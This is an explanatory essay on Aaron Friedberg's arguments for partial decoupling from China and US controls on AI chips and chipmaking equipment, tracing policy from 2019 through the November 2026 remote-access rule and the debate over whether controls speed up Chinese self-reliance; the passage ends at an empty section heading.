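# Aaron Friedberg on export controls, semiconductors and technological decoupling from China

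## Partial disengagement: how much separation Friedberg wants

Aaron Friedberg is an American political scientist who writes about the rivalry between the United States and China. He taught at Princeton University until he retired in 2026. From 2003 to 2005 he advised Vice President Dick Cheney on national security, and he has since served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. He argues that the United States should stop treating China as an ordinary trading partner and should restrict the flow of advanced technology to it. He held this view well before October 2022, when the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make advanced chips.

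An export control is a rule that forbids the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Inbound investment screening is government review of foreign purchases of domestic companies, or of stakes in them. Outbound investment limits restrict funding by a country's own investors for listed technologies in a rival country. Technological decoupling is a much looser term for any reduction in technology trade, investment and research ties between two countries, from a ban on a single telecoms supplier to a complete break.

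We therefore learn very little from the fact that Friedberg favours decoupling. He explained in detail how much separation he wants in a November 2019 report with Charles Boustany, a former congressman from Louisiana. The two men chaired a taskforce on economic strategy toward China at the National Bureau of Asian Research, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Over a dozen specialists took part, but the report's conclusions are Boustany and Friedberg's alone. *Partial Disengagement* (Boustany and Friedberg 2019) recommends partly closing the American and Chinese economies to each other, well short of a full break.

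### Four possible relationships

Boustany and Friedberg classify relations between the United States and China by how open each economy is to the other. If both are open, the result is free trade, and if both are closed, it is a new Cold War, or containment. Before 2017 the US economy was open and the Chinese economy partly closed, which they call the status quo. Under partial disengagement, both are partly closed.

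Free trade is the option they would prefer. They would accept a China richer and more powerful than the United States if economic opening there eventually brought political liberalization, because shared values would remove most of the strategic worry. So they object to the regime at least as much as to the country's size. But they suspect that the Chinese economy will not truly open while the Communist Party rules, so they would keep pressing for free trade without basing their plans on it.

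They reject a full break because of the harm it would do. China would probably suffer more at first, since the United States matters more to the Chinese economy than the other way round. After that, the outcome would depend on other countries. If the other rich democracies joined in, China's losses would grow. If the United States damaged its alliances by trying to force them to join, it could end up isolating itself.

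They argue that the status quo is lopsided. The Chinese government had long kept foreign companies out of sectors it considers strategic and restricted purchases of foreign telecoms equipment, while Chinese firms could buy, invest and recruit in the United States with few limits. In their view, China had already begun to disengage, and the United States would only be following.

By 2019 the Trump administration had partly adopted the policy but had not committed to it. Its tariffs were supposed to force China to open up, while its new investment screening and export controls closed parts of the US economy. Boustany and Friedberg wanted the administration to choose selective closure deliberately and to seek a ceasefire in the tariff war. Under one version of the ceasefire, the United States would lower its barriers to Chinese clothing, toys, furniture and consumer electronics, and China would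 drop its tariffs on American farm goods and raw materials, so a good deal of ordinary trade would continue.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for partial disengagement runs roughly as follows.

1. The Communist Party treats economic policy as a means to power, both its own power inside China and China's power abroad. Its leaders care about who gains more from trade, and not only about whether both sides gain.
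2. US pressure alone will not change this. Subsidies, forced technology transfer and control over nominally private firms help to keep the party in power, so its leaders will not bargain them away.
3. Commercial and military technology cannot be cleanly separated. Nobody can say early on what a new technology will mostly be good for, and the Chinese government promotes sharing between its civilian and military sectors.
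4. An open US economy therefore adds to the strength of a hostile state, and the US government has to narrow some of the flows of goods, capital, people and know-how.

Fresh evidence supported the second premise. After several rounds of tariffs, the Chinese government had signalled that it would buy more American farm products, but it showed no sign of giving up its industrial policies. Boustany and Friedberg also think it conceivable that moderate economic reform, with the party still firmly in control, would make China a more capable and more dangerous competitor than it would otherwise be. This is in tension with their strategy's call for joint pressure on China to reform. If reform might make China a stronger rival, the restrictions cannot just be bargaining chips, to be lifted when Chinese trade practices improve.

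In *The Growing Rivalry Between America and China and the Future of Globalization*, an article he wrote alone in the winter of 2021/22, Friedberg argues that the United States would have sound strategic reasons to slow China's progress even if Chinese behaviour improved at the margins. In 2019 he and Boustany had written that the purpose was "not to hold China down" but to preserve a margin of advantage for the democracies. The two statements are compatible, strictly speaking, because slowing China is one way to preserve that advantage, and slower diffusion of technology was already an explicit goal in 2019. But the emphasis has shifted. In the later article Friedberg lists among the benefits of closer trade among democracies that it would divert some trade from China and raise the democracies' growth relative to China's. That aim concerns the whole Chinese economy and goes well beyond keeping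 particular technologies out of Chinese hands.

The third premise is probably the most important to the argument. Export controls have traditionally covered goods with an obvious military use, and many experts in 2019 wanted to keep it that way. Officials used that test to decide where controls should stop, but it is too narrow if the rivalry is also about wealth and nobody can tell military from civilian technology in time.

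### What to close, and how tightly

Boustany and Friedberg want their defensive measures to make the United States less vulnerable to surveillance and sabotage, remove dependencies that the Chinese government could exploit, and slow the spread of technology to China.

To guard against surveillance and sabotage, they would exclude Chinese companies from federal procurement, except perhaps for routine off-the-shelf items, and Chinese equipment from the entire US telecoms system. Power generation, railways and water systems would likely need similar rules. But they oppose a blanket ban on Chinese IT products, which a May 2019 executive order seemed to permit. They argue that a ban would be expensive and intrusive and that substitutes are often lacking, and they do not see how it would improve security. They would try to trace every Chinese-made component only in weapons, communications and other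 defence systems.

Dependence poses a different danger, which is that supplies could stop. American arms manufacturers relied on China for rare earth minerals, specialized alloys, missile propellants and printed circuit boards, and there was a similar worry about medicines. Boustany and Friedberg want officials to start from realistic war plans, including one for a long conventional war with China, and work out what the country would need and where it would run short. Depending on the shortage, a stockpile or imports from allies might be enough, or the government might have to help build domestic capacity. They insist on this procedure partly because they distrust appeals to "national security" by people who want tariffs, and they cite the Trump administration's duties on Canadian steel and aluminium as an example.

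Apart from theft, they identify three ways technology reaches China, and they would restrict each to a different degree.

Friedberg and his coauthor favor the tightest restrictions on *investment*. Chinese companies that buy into American technology firms often use state money or follow state direction, even when they are nominally private. The United States would lose little by closing this channel, since Chinese capital is a small fraction of all its foreign investment. Friedberg and his coauthor therefore welcome a 2018 law that widened inbound screening, but consider it only a partial response. They say almost nothing about American money going into China. They call the growth of US portfolio investment there important but leave it outside the scope of their report.

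Boustany and Friedberg would place the fewest restrictions on *people*. They think it would be a serious mistake to refuse visas to all Chinese students, as some in Washington had proposed. Of roughly 340,000 Chinese nationals then studying in the United States, only about 15 percent were doctoral students, and the rest were very unlikely to learn anything that threatened American security. Among Chinese students who finished US doctorates in science and engineering between 2012 and 2015, 83 percent planned to stay in the country. Boustany and Friedberg would still bar students and researchers whom the government has reason to link to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, and would forbid federally funded scientists to run joint projects with institutions tied to it.

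*Exports* fall in between, and the advice on them is the least definite. Boustany and Friedberg want controls to cover more than items with direct military application. They also take the drawbacks seriously. Lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research, licence applications slow product development, and a foreign competitor may sell China the same thing. To limit the damage, they would start with technologies in which the United States and a few friendly countries are jointly ahead, and would restrict know-how and machinery before finished products, as with semiconductors. They do not say how far to go after that.

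Boustany and Friedberg do not expect these measures to work by themselves, because no export control would make up for an American failure to invest. Chinese spending on research and development had grown by about 18 percent a year since the turn of the century and had reached 45 percent of the American level, or 88 percent after adjusting for price differences. They therefore ask for major new public spending on basic research and education, and for immigration rules that keep attracting foreign scientists. But they cite projections that federal interest payments would overtake defence spending by 2029, and they describe the political compromises needed to free up the money as virtually impossible to imagine.

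This is a bigger difficulty for the strategy than they acknowledge. A president can impose many restrictions quickly, without Congress and at little visible cost to the budget. Congress has to vote for research funding, which then takes years to produce results. A government that likes the strategy will find the defensive half easy to adopt, but they say that half is insufficient without the other.

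### How partial is partial?

Almost everyone in the debate says that decoupling should be limited, so the important question is where the limits should be. Jon Bateman, a technology-policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has pressed advocates of decoupling on this question, though he did not single out Friedberg. In *On Decoupling*, Bateman (2020) asked whether the objective was to maximize American security and prosperity or to contain China's rise, since these goals often conflict. He also asked how broad the controls should be, since sweeping controls could slow American innovation and even lead to a total rupture, while narrow ones might fail to stop exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

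Bateman's longer treatment, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), came out in April 2022, a few months before the chip controls. In the foreword, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether the United States would cut 15 percent of its technology ties with China or 85 percent. Bateman writes that few proposals explain in any detail where to draw the boundary. He thinks that vagueness is itself dangerous, because a government that intends a modest separation can end up with a large one. Companies and universities that expect further restrictions pull out early to protect themselves. The Chinese government retaliates, which creates pressure for another American response. And US politicians find controls on China easy to impose and hard to lift.

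One of his examples bears directly on the 2019 advice about people. In July 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges accusing six Chinese researchers of hiding ties to the People's Liberation Army, a measure about as narrow as Boustany and Friedberg could have wanted. More than a thousand other Chinese researchers then reportedly left the country, a number that surprised at least one US official. Prosecutors later dropped five of the six cases. Some of those who left may well have had military ties, and the Justice Department considered the exodus a success for deterrence. Still, it is hard to bar a small group and keep the door "as open as possible" for other researchers, because they cannot be sure whether they will be treated as part of that group.

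This objection is weak on IT products and students, where Boustany and Friedberg draw lines and explain them, but fairly strong on exports. They give up military use as the test, for good reasons, and replace it mostly with advice about priorities. They suggest beginning where only a few friendly countries hold the technology, and controlling know-how and machinery rather than finished products that a Chinese buyer could not easily copy. That helps an official decide where to start and would spare some finished goods, but it does not establish which technologies the United States should leave alone. The stated goal is a margin of advantage in "many, if not all" of the areas critical to future wealth and military power, and very little advanced technology falls clearly outside that description.

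Bateman proposes a stricter test. He would impose new controls where China seems close to an advantage that is unique, strategically significant and long-lasting, and use the time gained to invest at home. In his view, 5G network equipment meets the test but consumer smartphones do not. Officials could disagree endlessly about what counts as "close", but they would at least have grounds to reject some proposed controls. Friedberg could fairly answer that the controls would come too late, because by the time a Chinese lead is visible the know-how has already moved.

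### The exchange with Burrows and Manning

In his 2021/22 article, Friedberg considers five futures for the world economy. He thinks a collapse into self-sufficient national economies and a Chinese-led global order are both unlikely. A return to full integration would be desirable only if China changed in ways he regards as out of reach. He considers regional blocs plausible but risky, because an Asian bloc centred on China could shut the United States out. He prefers the fifth option, a trading bloc mainly of democracies, somewhat like the Western economic system of the early Cold War. Its likely members produced over 60 percent of world output, against about 17 percent for China.

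Mathew Burrows, a former CIA officer, and Robert Manning, a former State Department official, objected to such a bloc in an exchange with Friedberg, *Fixing the Current System or Moving Toward a Value-Based Globalization?* (Burrows, Manning and Friedberg 2022). They argue that it would entrench a "fragmented, conflict-prone world based more on power and less on rules", and they doubt that any stable order in recent centuries has left out a major power. China is the leading trade partner of US allies in Europe and Asia. Democracies such as India, Brazil and Indonesia had just stayed neutral over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that they follow their interests more than their values. Poorer countries outside the bloc would come to depend more on China. Burrows and Manning would rather repair the existing system and have the allies jointly threaten to close their markets to China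 unless it stops stealing intellectual property and opens its own. They point out that the Chinese Communist Party has corrected itself before, when Deng Xiaoping introduced market reforms after the disasters of Mao's rule.

Friedberg replies bluntly that his critics misunderstand the party's motives and never explain how anyone could make China follow the rules of a repaired system when it does not follow the present ones. He also argues that their own plan requires the bloc they reject, because rich democracies can sustain a threat to close their markets only if they act together. He denies that he wants a club for democracies only. The bloc would be part of a larger world economy and would continue to trade and invest with China, though with more restrictions and closer monitoring. Friedberg wrote the reply some months after publishing *Getting China Wrong* (2022), which he cites on the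 failed assumptions of engagement and on the party's economic strategy, and he still favored partial separation.

His point about the joint threat is a good one, and it narrows his critics' disagreement with him. He is less convincing on conflict. He answers that the fragmented world they fear is the one "in which we now find ourselves", so the task is to protect liberal rules in part of it and generate the power to defend them. That may be true, but a bloc could still deepen a division it did not create, and he does not argue that a bloc would make war less likely. He also does not address the Deng example directly, but cites Xi Jinping's stated aim of greater self-reliance as evidence that the party is heading the other way.

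Friedberg concedes that a divided world economy will be less efficient and that allies will find it hard to harmonize their policies. He also accepts that wider foreign access to the US market, even for friendly countries, was politically impossible for the time being. This last concession weakens his case, because in 2019 he and Boustany had counted on new trade agreements with Europe and Asia to fuel growth among the democracies while they restricted their dealings with China. Without those agreements, the US government has to ask its allies to give up Chinese business but cannot offer them more American business in return.

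## Chips and chipmaking equipment: what to restrict and why

Boustany and Friedberg advised Washington in 2019 to worry less about chips than about the means of making them. A Chinese company that buys an advanced processor cannot easily work out from it how to make another, so it has to keep buying. If it buys the machines and the know-how to run them, it can produce chips for years and get better at it. Chip sales would also continue to fund American research. Restricting the machinery but not the chips therefore looked like a way to slow China down at fairly low cost.

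Boustany and Friedberg also had some evidence that a control on chipmaking equipment could work. A handful of companies and governments were already fending off Chinese attempts to acquire the technology, each to protect its own interests. They saw this as "a kind of tacit export-control regime" that a formal one could build on.

The 2019 report's reasoning covers what a buyer can learn from a chip but not how the buyer can use it. A buyer can train an AI model on a processor without copying it. The report lists AI among the technologies that the Chinese leadership hoped to master, but its advice on export controls does not connect that ambition with chip sales.

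### The controls, 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, restricted exports to China of both chips and chipmaking equipment.

A chip needed a licence for sale to China if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep sharing their results. The A100, then a standard AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it and its faster successor, the H100.

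The bureau's equipment controls depended mainly on which factory would receive the items. Suppliers needed a licence to send almost any American item to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. For processors, that meant roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, and memory chips had similar cut-offs. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such plants, even if they worked for a foreign company. The rule also applied to advanced chips that foreign factories made with American software or machinery, so a Taiwanese manufacturer could not simply replace Nvidia as China's supplier.

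Under a licence requirement, the seller applies, naming the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve, refuse or attach conditions. The bureau said it would presume refusal for most of these items, which came close to a ban in practice. But a president can reverse that presumption without changing the list of restricted goods, which made the later policy shifts quite easy.

Nvidia soon met the limit by slowing the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes per second, without reducing its computing performance, and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. It also began to measure performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting one large chip into several small ones. It created a lower tier of restricted chips that for many designs began at a score of 2,400, and extended licence requirements to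 more than 40 other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 the bureau extended its controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

The Biden administration's last big step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with added controls on the trained parameters of some AI models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule.

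### The choke point

Friedberg defended the chip controls in a September 2025 filmed interview with the political commentator Bill Kristol (*Aaron Friedberg*, Conversations with Bill Kristol). He argued that the United States has strategic and economic reasons to keep China from taking the lead in AI. The most advanced AI requires a great deal of computing power, which requires advanced semiconductors. American companies designed those semiconductors, and manufacturers built them with machinery based largely on American intellectual property, so Washington could cut off or constrict the supply.

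In Friedberg's terms, computing power is China's choke point, meaning an input that a rival needs, cannot soon replace, and can get only from one country or a few that cooperate. He attributes the term to the Chinese.

Friedberg concedes that the first step in this argument is open to some doubt, since Chinese developers had made advances that relied less on raw computing power, and experts disagreed about how well the controls were working. This probably weakens his case less than it seems to, because a developer who learns to get more out of each chip still benefits from having more chips, as do American developers who adopt the same techniques.

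The last link is weaker. American designs and tools give Washington a veto over many sales, but the most advanced chips come from Taiwanese factories, and some indispensable machines come from Dutch and Japanese firms, whose governments have to agree to restrictions. Rules about where processors may be shipped also don't stop a company in Beijing from renting time on processors in Malaysia or Singapore. The US government did not take general action on this until November 2026.

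Friedberg worries about China getting ahead in AI. In 2019 he and Boustany expected AI to raise Chinese productivity as wages rose, help China's weapons match or overtake American ones, and let the party carry out surveillance more extensively than twentieth-century dictatorships could. In 2025 he also mentioned a Chinese company that was reportedly experimenting with AI to make fake social-media content more convincing, presumably to influence elections. His case for the controls does not include the possibility that developers, American or Chinese, could lose control of a very capable system. People who do fear this often support chip controls too, but their case, unlike his, also depends on whether an American lead would make American developers more careful.

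### Did Friedberg change his mind?

Friedberg changed his position on chips. In 2019 he and Boustany preferred controls on tools to controls on products, and gave high-end semiconductors as their example of a product that could be left unrestricted. By 2025 he was defending controls on both chips and tools as parts of one policy.

One reasonable way to reconcile the positions is to treat an AI chip as production machinery that makes AI models. If the principle is to sell China goods but not the means of making them, then an official concerned with AI should withhold the chip for the same reason that an official concerned with chips withholds the lithography machine. Circumstances had also changed, as developers' demand for computing power grew enormously after 2019 and chips became the scarce ingredient in a technology that both governments considered decisive. Friedberg does not make this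 argument, and it has a weakness. Most advanced products are tools for making something else, so officials who apply the principle this broadly would have no clear place to stop.

Friedberg's positions on research funding are harder to reconcile. In 2019 he and Boustany counted the loss of research money as a serious drawback of export controls. In 2025 he attributed the same argument to others, who say Nvidia should be allowed to sell to a huge market and put the profits into staying ahead. He then rejected a related claim, that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, but did not return to research funding. He may think Nvidia has more than enough money, which would be a reasonable answer, but he did not say so.

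Friedberg's language about China's progress has changed less than it seems. The 2019 report said that the purpose was "not to hold China down", while in a 2025 interview he said that the United States should be "trying to slow down China's development". But the 2019 report already treated slowing China as part of the plan, since it objected that badly designed controls could hurt American firms "without effectively slowing China's progress". The 2025 remark also comes at the end of a discussion of chips, so Friedberg may well have meant technological development rather than the growth of the whole economy.

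Friedberg's aim in 2019, a "margin of advantage", implied a limit to how large a lead the United States needed. An official with that aim could allow the sale of chips a generation or two behind the best, and raise the threshold as American technology improved. US policy worked roughly like this until September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country now needed as large a lead as possible in some technologies. In 2025 Friedberg no longer mentioned a limit, and his remarks fit Sullivan's standard better than his own from 2019. This difference determined his view of the H20, a less advanced chip.

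### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its arithmetic score is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. Friedberg was fairly relaxed about companies designing chips to fall just under the limit, and said that perhaps nobody could expect them to behave otherwise. The H20 is also more capable than its score indicates, because it has more and faster memory than the H100, which matters a lot for running a finished model, as opposed to training a new one.

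The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. It began issuing licences in August, after the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, found it unclear whether the aim was to gain a bargaining chip, raise revenue or protect the American lead. The administration also restricted chip-design software in May and lifted that restriction in July. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to expand the revenue arrangement, asking, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" (Fortune, 2025).

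One of Friedberg's two objections was legal. He argued tentatively that the payment works like a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids, and noted that experts were still debating this. The administration could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, but a company that needs a licence to sell can hardly refuse. Friedberg did not mention that the law under which the bureau issues licences also prohibits fees for considering an application. His legal objection concerns only the payment, so it would not have applied if the government had granted Nvidia the licences for free.

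The strategic objection would have remained, because Friedberg thought the chips would add to China's computing capacity and so to its AI, though he accepted that there was a case for selling them. Chinese companies could buy them and keep developing their own. His argument depends partly on the H20 being better than what Chinese factories could make, and he was not entirely sure that it was ("I guess", he said). But extra chips of similar quality would also be useful to China when domestic ones are scarce. He suspected that the decision was mostly about bringing dollars into the Treasury, and a revenue share does give the government a reason to want more sales, whatever its security officials think.

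China's response puzzled Friedberg. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had tried to calm critics by saying that the United States was not selling its best chips, and the Chinese government then told companies not to buy the H20. Friedberg guessed that China might be holding out to give Nvidia a motive to lobby Washington for permission to sell something better. He said that the American decision to allow sales seemed to be "opening a floodgate".

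### From the H200 to the Nvidia affair

In December 2025 the administration relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, and the bureau began to approve licences case by case for that chip and a comparable one from AMD, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. The H200 has an arithmetic score of about 15,800, more than three times the original limit and six to seven times the H20's score. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing described it as the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, less advanced than the Blackwell chips that President Trump had decided to withhold. Some analysts feared that Nvidia would use scarce manufacturing capacity on Chinese orders and leave American customers with fewer chips.

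Sullivan called the decision "nuts". An article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, partly defended it on the grounds that officials have to weigh the advantage they are protecting against other interests, such as American companies' share of the world market. The defence applied only if superintelligence was not imminent, which looks less safe to assume in December 2026 than it did a year earlier. Friedberg's argument does not depend on superintelligence, because he would want China to have less AI even if it brought only ordinary military and economic gains.

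The H200 decision fits his guess about the floodgate, but does not show that Chinese buyers' reluctance or Nvidia's lobbying caused the decision. Friedberg explained the administration's softening differently in Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Aaron Friedberg on the Iran War and the View from Beijing* (2026), recorded in March. He said that after Trump imposed tariffs and threatened more export controls, the Chinese government restricted rare earth minerals, which it dominates, and the Americans "very quickly backed away". Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, likewise traces what he calls a "tech détente" to the rare earth controls, and considers the loosening on AI chips its most worrying part.

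This complicates the choke-point argument, because a choke point is less useful to a government that cannot exploit it without suffering serious harm in return. Friedberg and Boustany had warned about rare earths in 2019, and in 2025 the US government found that it depended on China for materials it could not quickly replace. By Friedberg's own account, then, the Chinese government's ability to retaliate limited Washington's control over chips. He favours developing other sources of these minerals, which he expects to take a long time.

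Friedberg was gloomier in May 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in China. He said in Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Aaron Friedberg on Fallout from the China Summit* (2026) that he could not tell what the American strategy was beyond trade deals, or whether there was one. He doubted that the Chinese side had expected the meeting to bring any relaxation of export controls. He added that any appearance of retreat on the controls would make it harder to get allies to cooperate. Neither conversation mentions Nvidia or the H200, but his objections to the H20 would apply even more strongly to a more powerful chip.

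Friedberg gives Trump's first term a lot of credit for breaking with the old policy, though he found the execution sporadic. He thinks Biden's officials pursued the new approach more systematically, if perhaps not fast enough, and that pressure from Republicans helped keep them tough. In September 2025 he said that a year earlier he would have called a softer second Trump term the worst possible outcome, and that the country seemed to be heading towards it.

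The government tightened the policy again in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia. CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) that the chief executive's resignation had heightened concern that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia's chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. Days later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on this remote access. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

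The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count as one. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule follows from the choke-point argument, since it controls the use of computing power as well as the shipment of chips. Eleven months earlier, the same administration had moved to allow H200 exports to China itself.

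Betz (2026) recounts in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* that Huang was back after 11 days. He then faced questions from Congress and said he did not believe he had given the woman sensitive information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that he also denied that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Commerce Department investigators began examining in 2024, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The allegations about Megaspeed rest mostly on unnamed officials, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are already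 investigating Nvidia's Chinese sales and the licences the administration granted.

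## Do controls backfire by speeding up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's progress towards making its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American computing power. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios from the research firm Rhodium Group dated December 2026, presents this as the main case against tightening. Huang's argument combines two objections, and critics often add a third about lost research money. The three should be considered separately because they require different evidence and Friedberg has answered some of them much better than others.

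### What the critics argue

Kumar (2025), a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, objects in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that export controls on China "only pushed it to build its own AI machine". CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which three analysts at the Washington think tank wrote in March 2026, gives the best account of how this could happen. Chinese officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the companies mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, since any of them might suddenly lose its foreign supply, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers as a result.

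Another objection is that controls could reduce American chip research, which companies fund from sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) puts US firms' sales in China at about $77 billion in 2024, half of the Chinese market. If they lose those sales, they can afford less research, while foreign competitors take the revenue and spend it on their own research. This would hurt the United States even if Chinese chips never improved.

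The dependence objection is that by refusing to sell, the United States gives up revenue for its firms and the ability to threaten to cut off hardware that Chinese developers build on. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, is among those who favour exporting American technology on a large scale. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) describes this policy as a bet that hardware sales will create loyalty to American software, and argues that the idea comes from 5G networks and does not suit AI. The Brookings article that partly defended the H200 decision cites work by James Lewis of CSIS on earlier controls that backfired. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* gives an example from the early internet age, when foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the US government lifted its controls.

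### Friedberg's reply

In his September 2025 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol, Friedberg called it misguided to claim that selling chips to China would discourage it from building its own. He argued that Xi Jinping and the party have already chosen self-reliance and put hundreds of billions of dollars into it. They have said that dependence is unacceptable, and he does not believe the present regime will ever willingly return to it. So if the United States offers chips better than China's own, Chinese companies can buy them while the domestic programme continues, which would give China computing power without giving the United States lasting leverage.

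This is a good answer to the dependence objection but a weaker one to the claim about Chinese industry. Friedberg argues from what Chinese leaders want, and a determined government can still get poor results. The CSIS analysts mostly describe what Chinese customers buy.

The Chinese government's instruction to companies not to buy the H20 complicates Friedberg's reply. He guessed that the government wanted Nvidia to lobby for permission to sell a better chip. A better chip, the H200, then became available, but the government still held back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200 sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to a Washington Times opinion article from around the time of Trump's May 2026 visit to China. According to CSIS, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly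 planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips. It may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but bargaining now seems a less complete explanation than it did in 2025.

The refusal supports Friedberg's view that China's leaders will not accept dependence. It fits less well with his prediction that China would buy and build at the same time. It also suggests that Chinese officials agree with his critics that imports hurt Chinese chipmakers, since the government would otherwise have much less reason to ration imports.

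### Chinese policy before October 2022

Friedberg is right that China's policy of semiconductor self-reliance came before the October 2022 controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014. CSIS estimates that China has since put about $150 billion of public money into the effort, which is less than Friedberg's "hundreds of billions". The government aimed for domestic suppliers to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand by the end of 2025. In 2019 Boustany and Friedberg already described self-reliance as a "long-sought objective".

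But American controls also began before 2022. In the early 2000s the United States tried to restrict China's access to high-performance processors, and the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind". *The End of Export Controls* reports that this made China try harder to build a chip industry. The United States added more restrictions in 2007, and in 2019 it targeted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. So Chinese leaders chose self-reliance before the controls that Friedberg was defending, but they had already experienced earlier American controls.

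The policy's results before 2022 are a bigger problem for his argument. Despite years of state support, Chinese toolmakers had only about 10 to 15 percent of their home market for chipmaking equipment. Even in 2025, Chinese-made chips met only about 30 percent of domestic demand, well short of the target. The government was determined and had money to spend, but it could not make companies want the products.

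### Does denial create captive customers?

Some of the most careful evidence comes from the 2007 rule, which restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 of them after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported goods that stayed on the list with firms that had imported only the removed goods, tracking both groups before and after the rule.

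The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell almost 90 percent relative to their earlier average, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Compared with the other group, the affected firms' research spending rose 49 percent and their patent applications rose 41 percent. Among Chinese suppliers that had sold the controlled goods to affected firms, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

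The response came mainly from firms the state did not own. This is a problem for Friedberg, because it suggests that private companies change their behaviour when they lose a supplier, whatever their government has already decided. But patents measure effort better than success, and Liu and colleagues do not show that Chinese firms ended up with better products than they could have imported. The machines for making advanced chips are also probably harder to replace than most items on the 2007 list.

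Even if controls make Chinese industry grow faster, they may leave China with less computing power. To use invented numbers, suppose that without American chips, Chinese factories produce 10 units of computing power in the first year and raise output by 10 units every year, because captive customers pay for expansion. If American companies sell China 15 units a year, the factories lose orders and raise output by only 5 units a year.

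| Year | No American sales: Chinese output | With American sales: Chinese output | With American sales: imports | With American sales: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 6 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 7 | 70 | 40 | 15 | 55 |

With sales, China gets more new computing power in each of the first three years than it would without them, the same amount in the fourth, and less from the fifth onwards. Its cumulative total is higher with sales until the seventh year, when both columns reach 280. After that, the total is higher without sales, which means the refusal to sell has backfired.

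Now suppose the factories could already sell everything they made because they were short of machines, not customers. Imports would displace nothing and would add 15 units a year while the shortage lasted. Controls on chips are therefore less likely to backfire if controls on equipment are working, which is a reason to combine them.

The answer also depends on which years matter. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI systems that build their own successors would give the leading country a decisive advantage. People who expect such an advantage soon have good reason to care mostly about the first rows of the table. Friedberg usually describes a long rivalry over wealth and power, so he ought to worry more about the later rows than other supporters of the controls do.

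### Chinese chips and equipment since 2022

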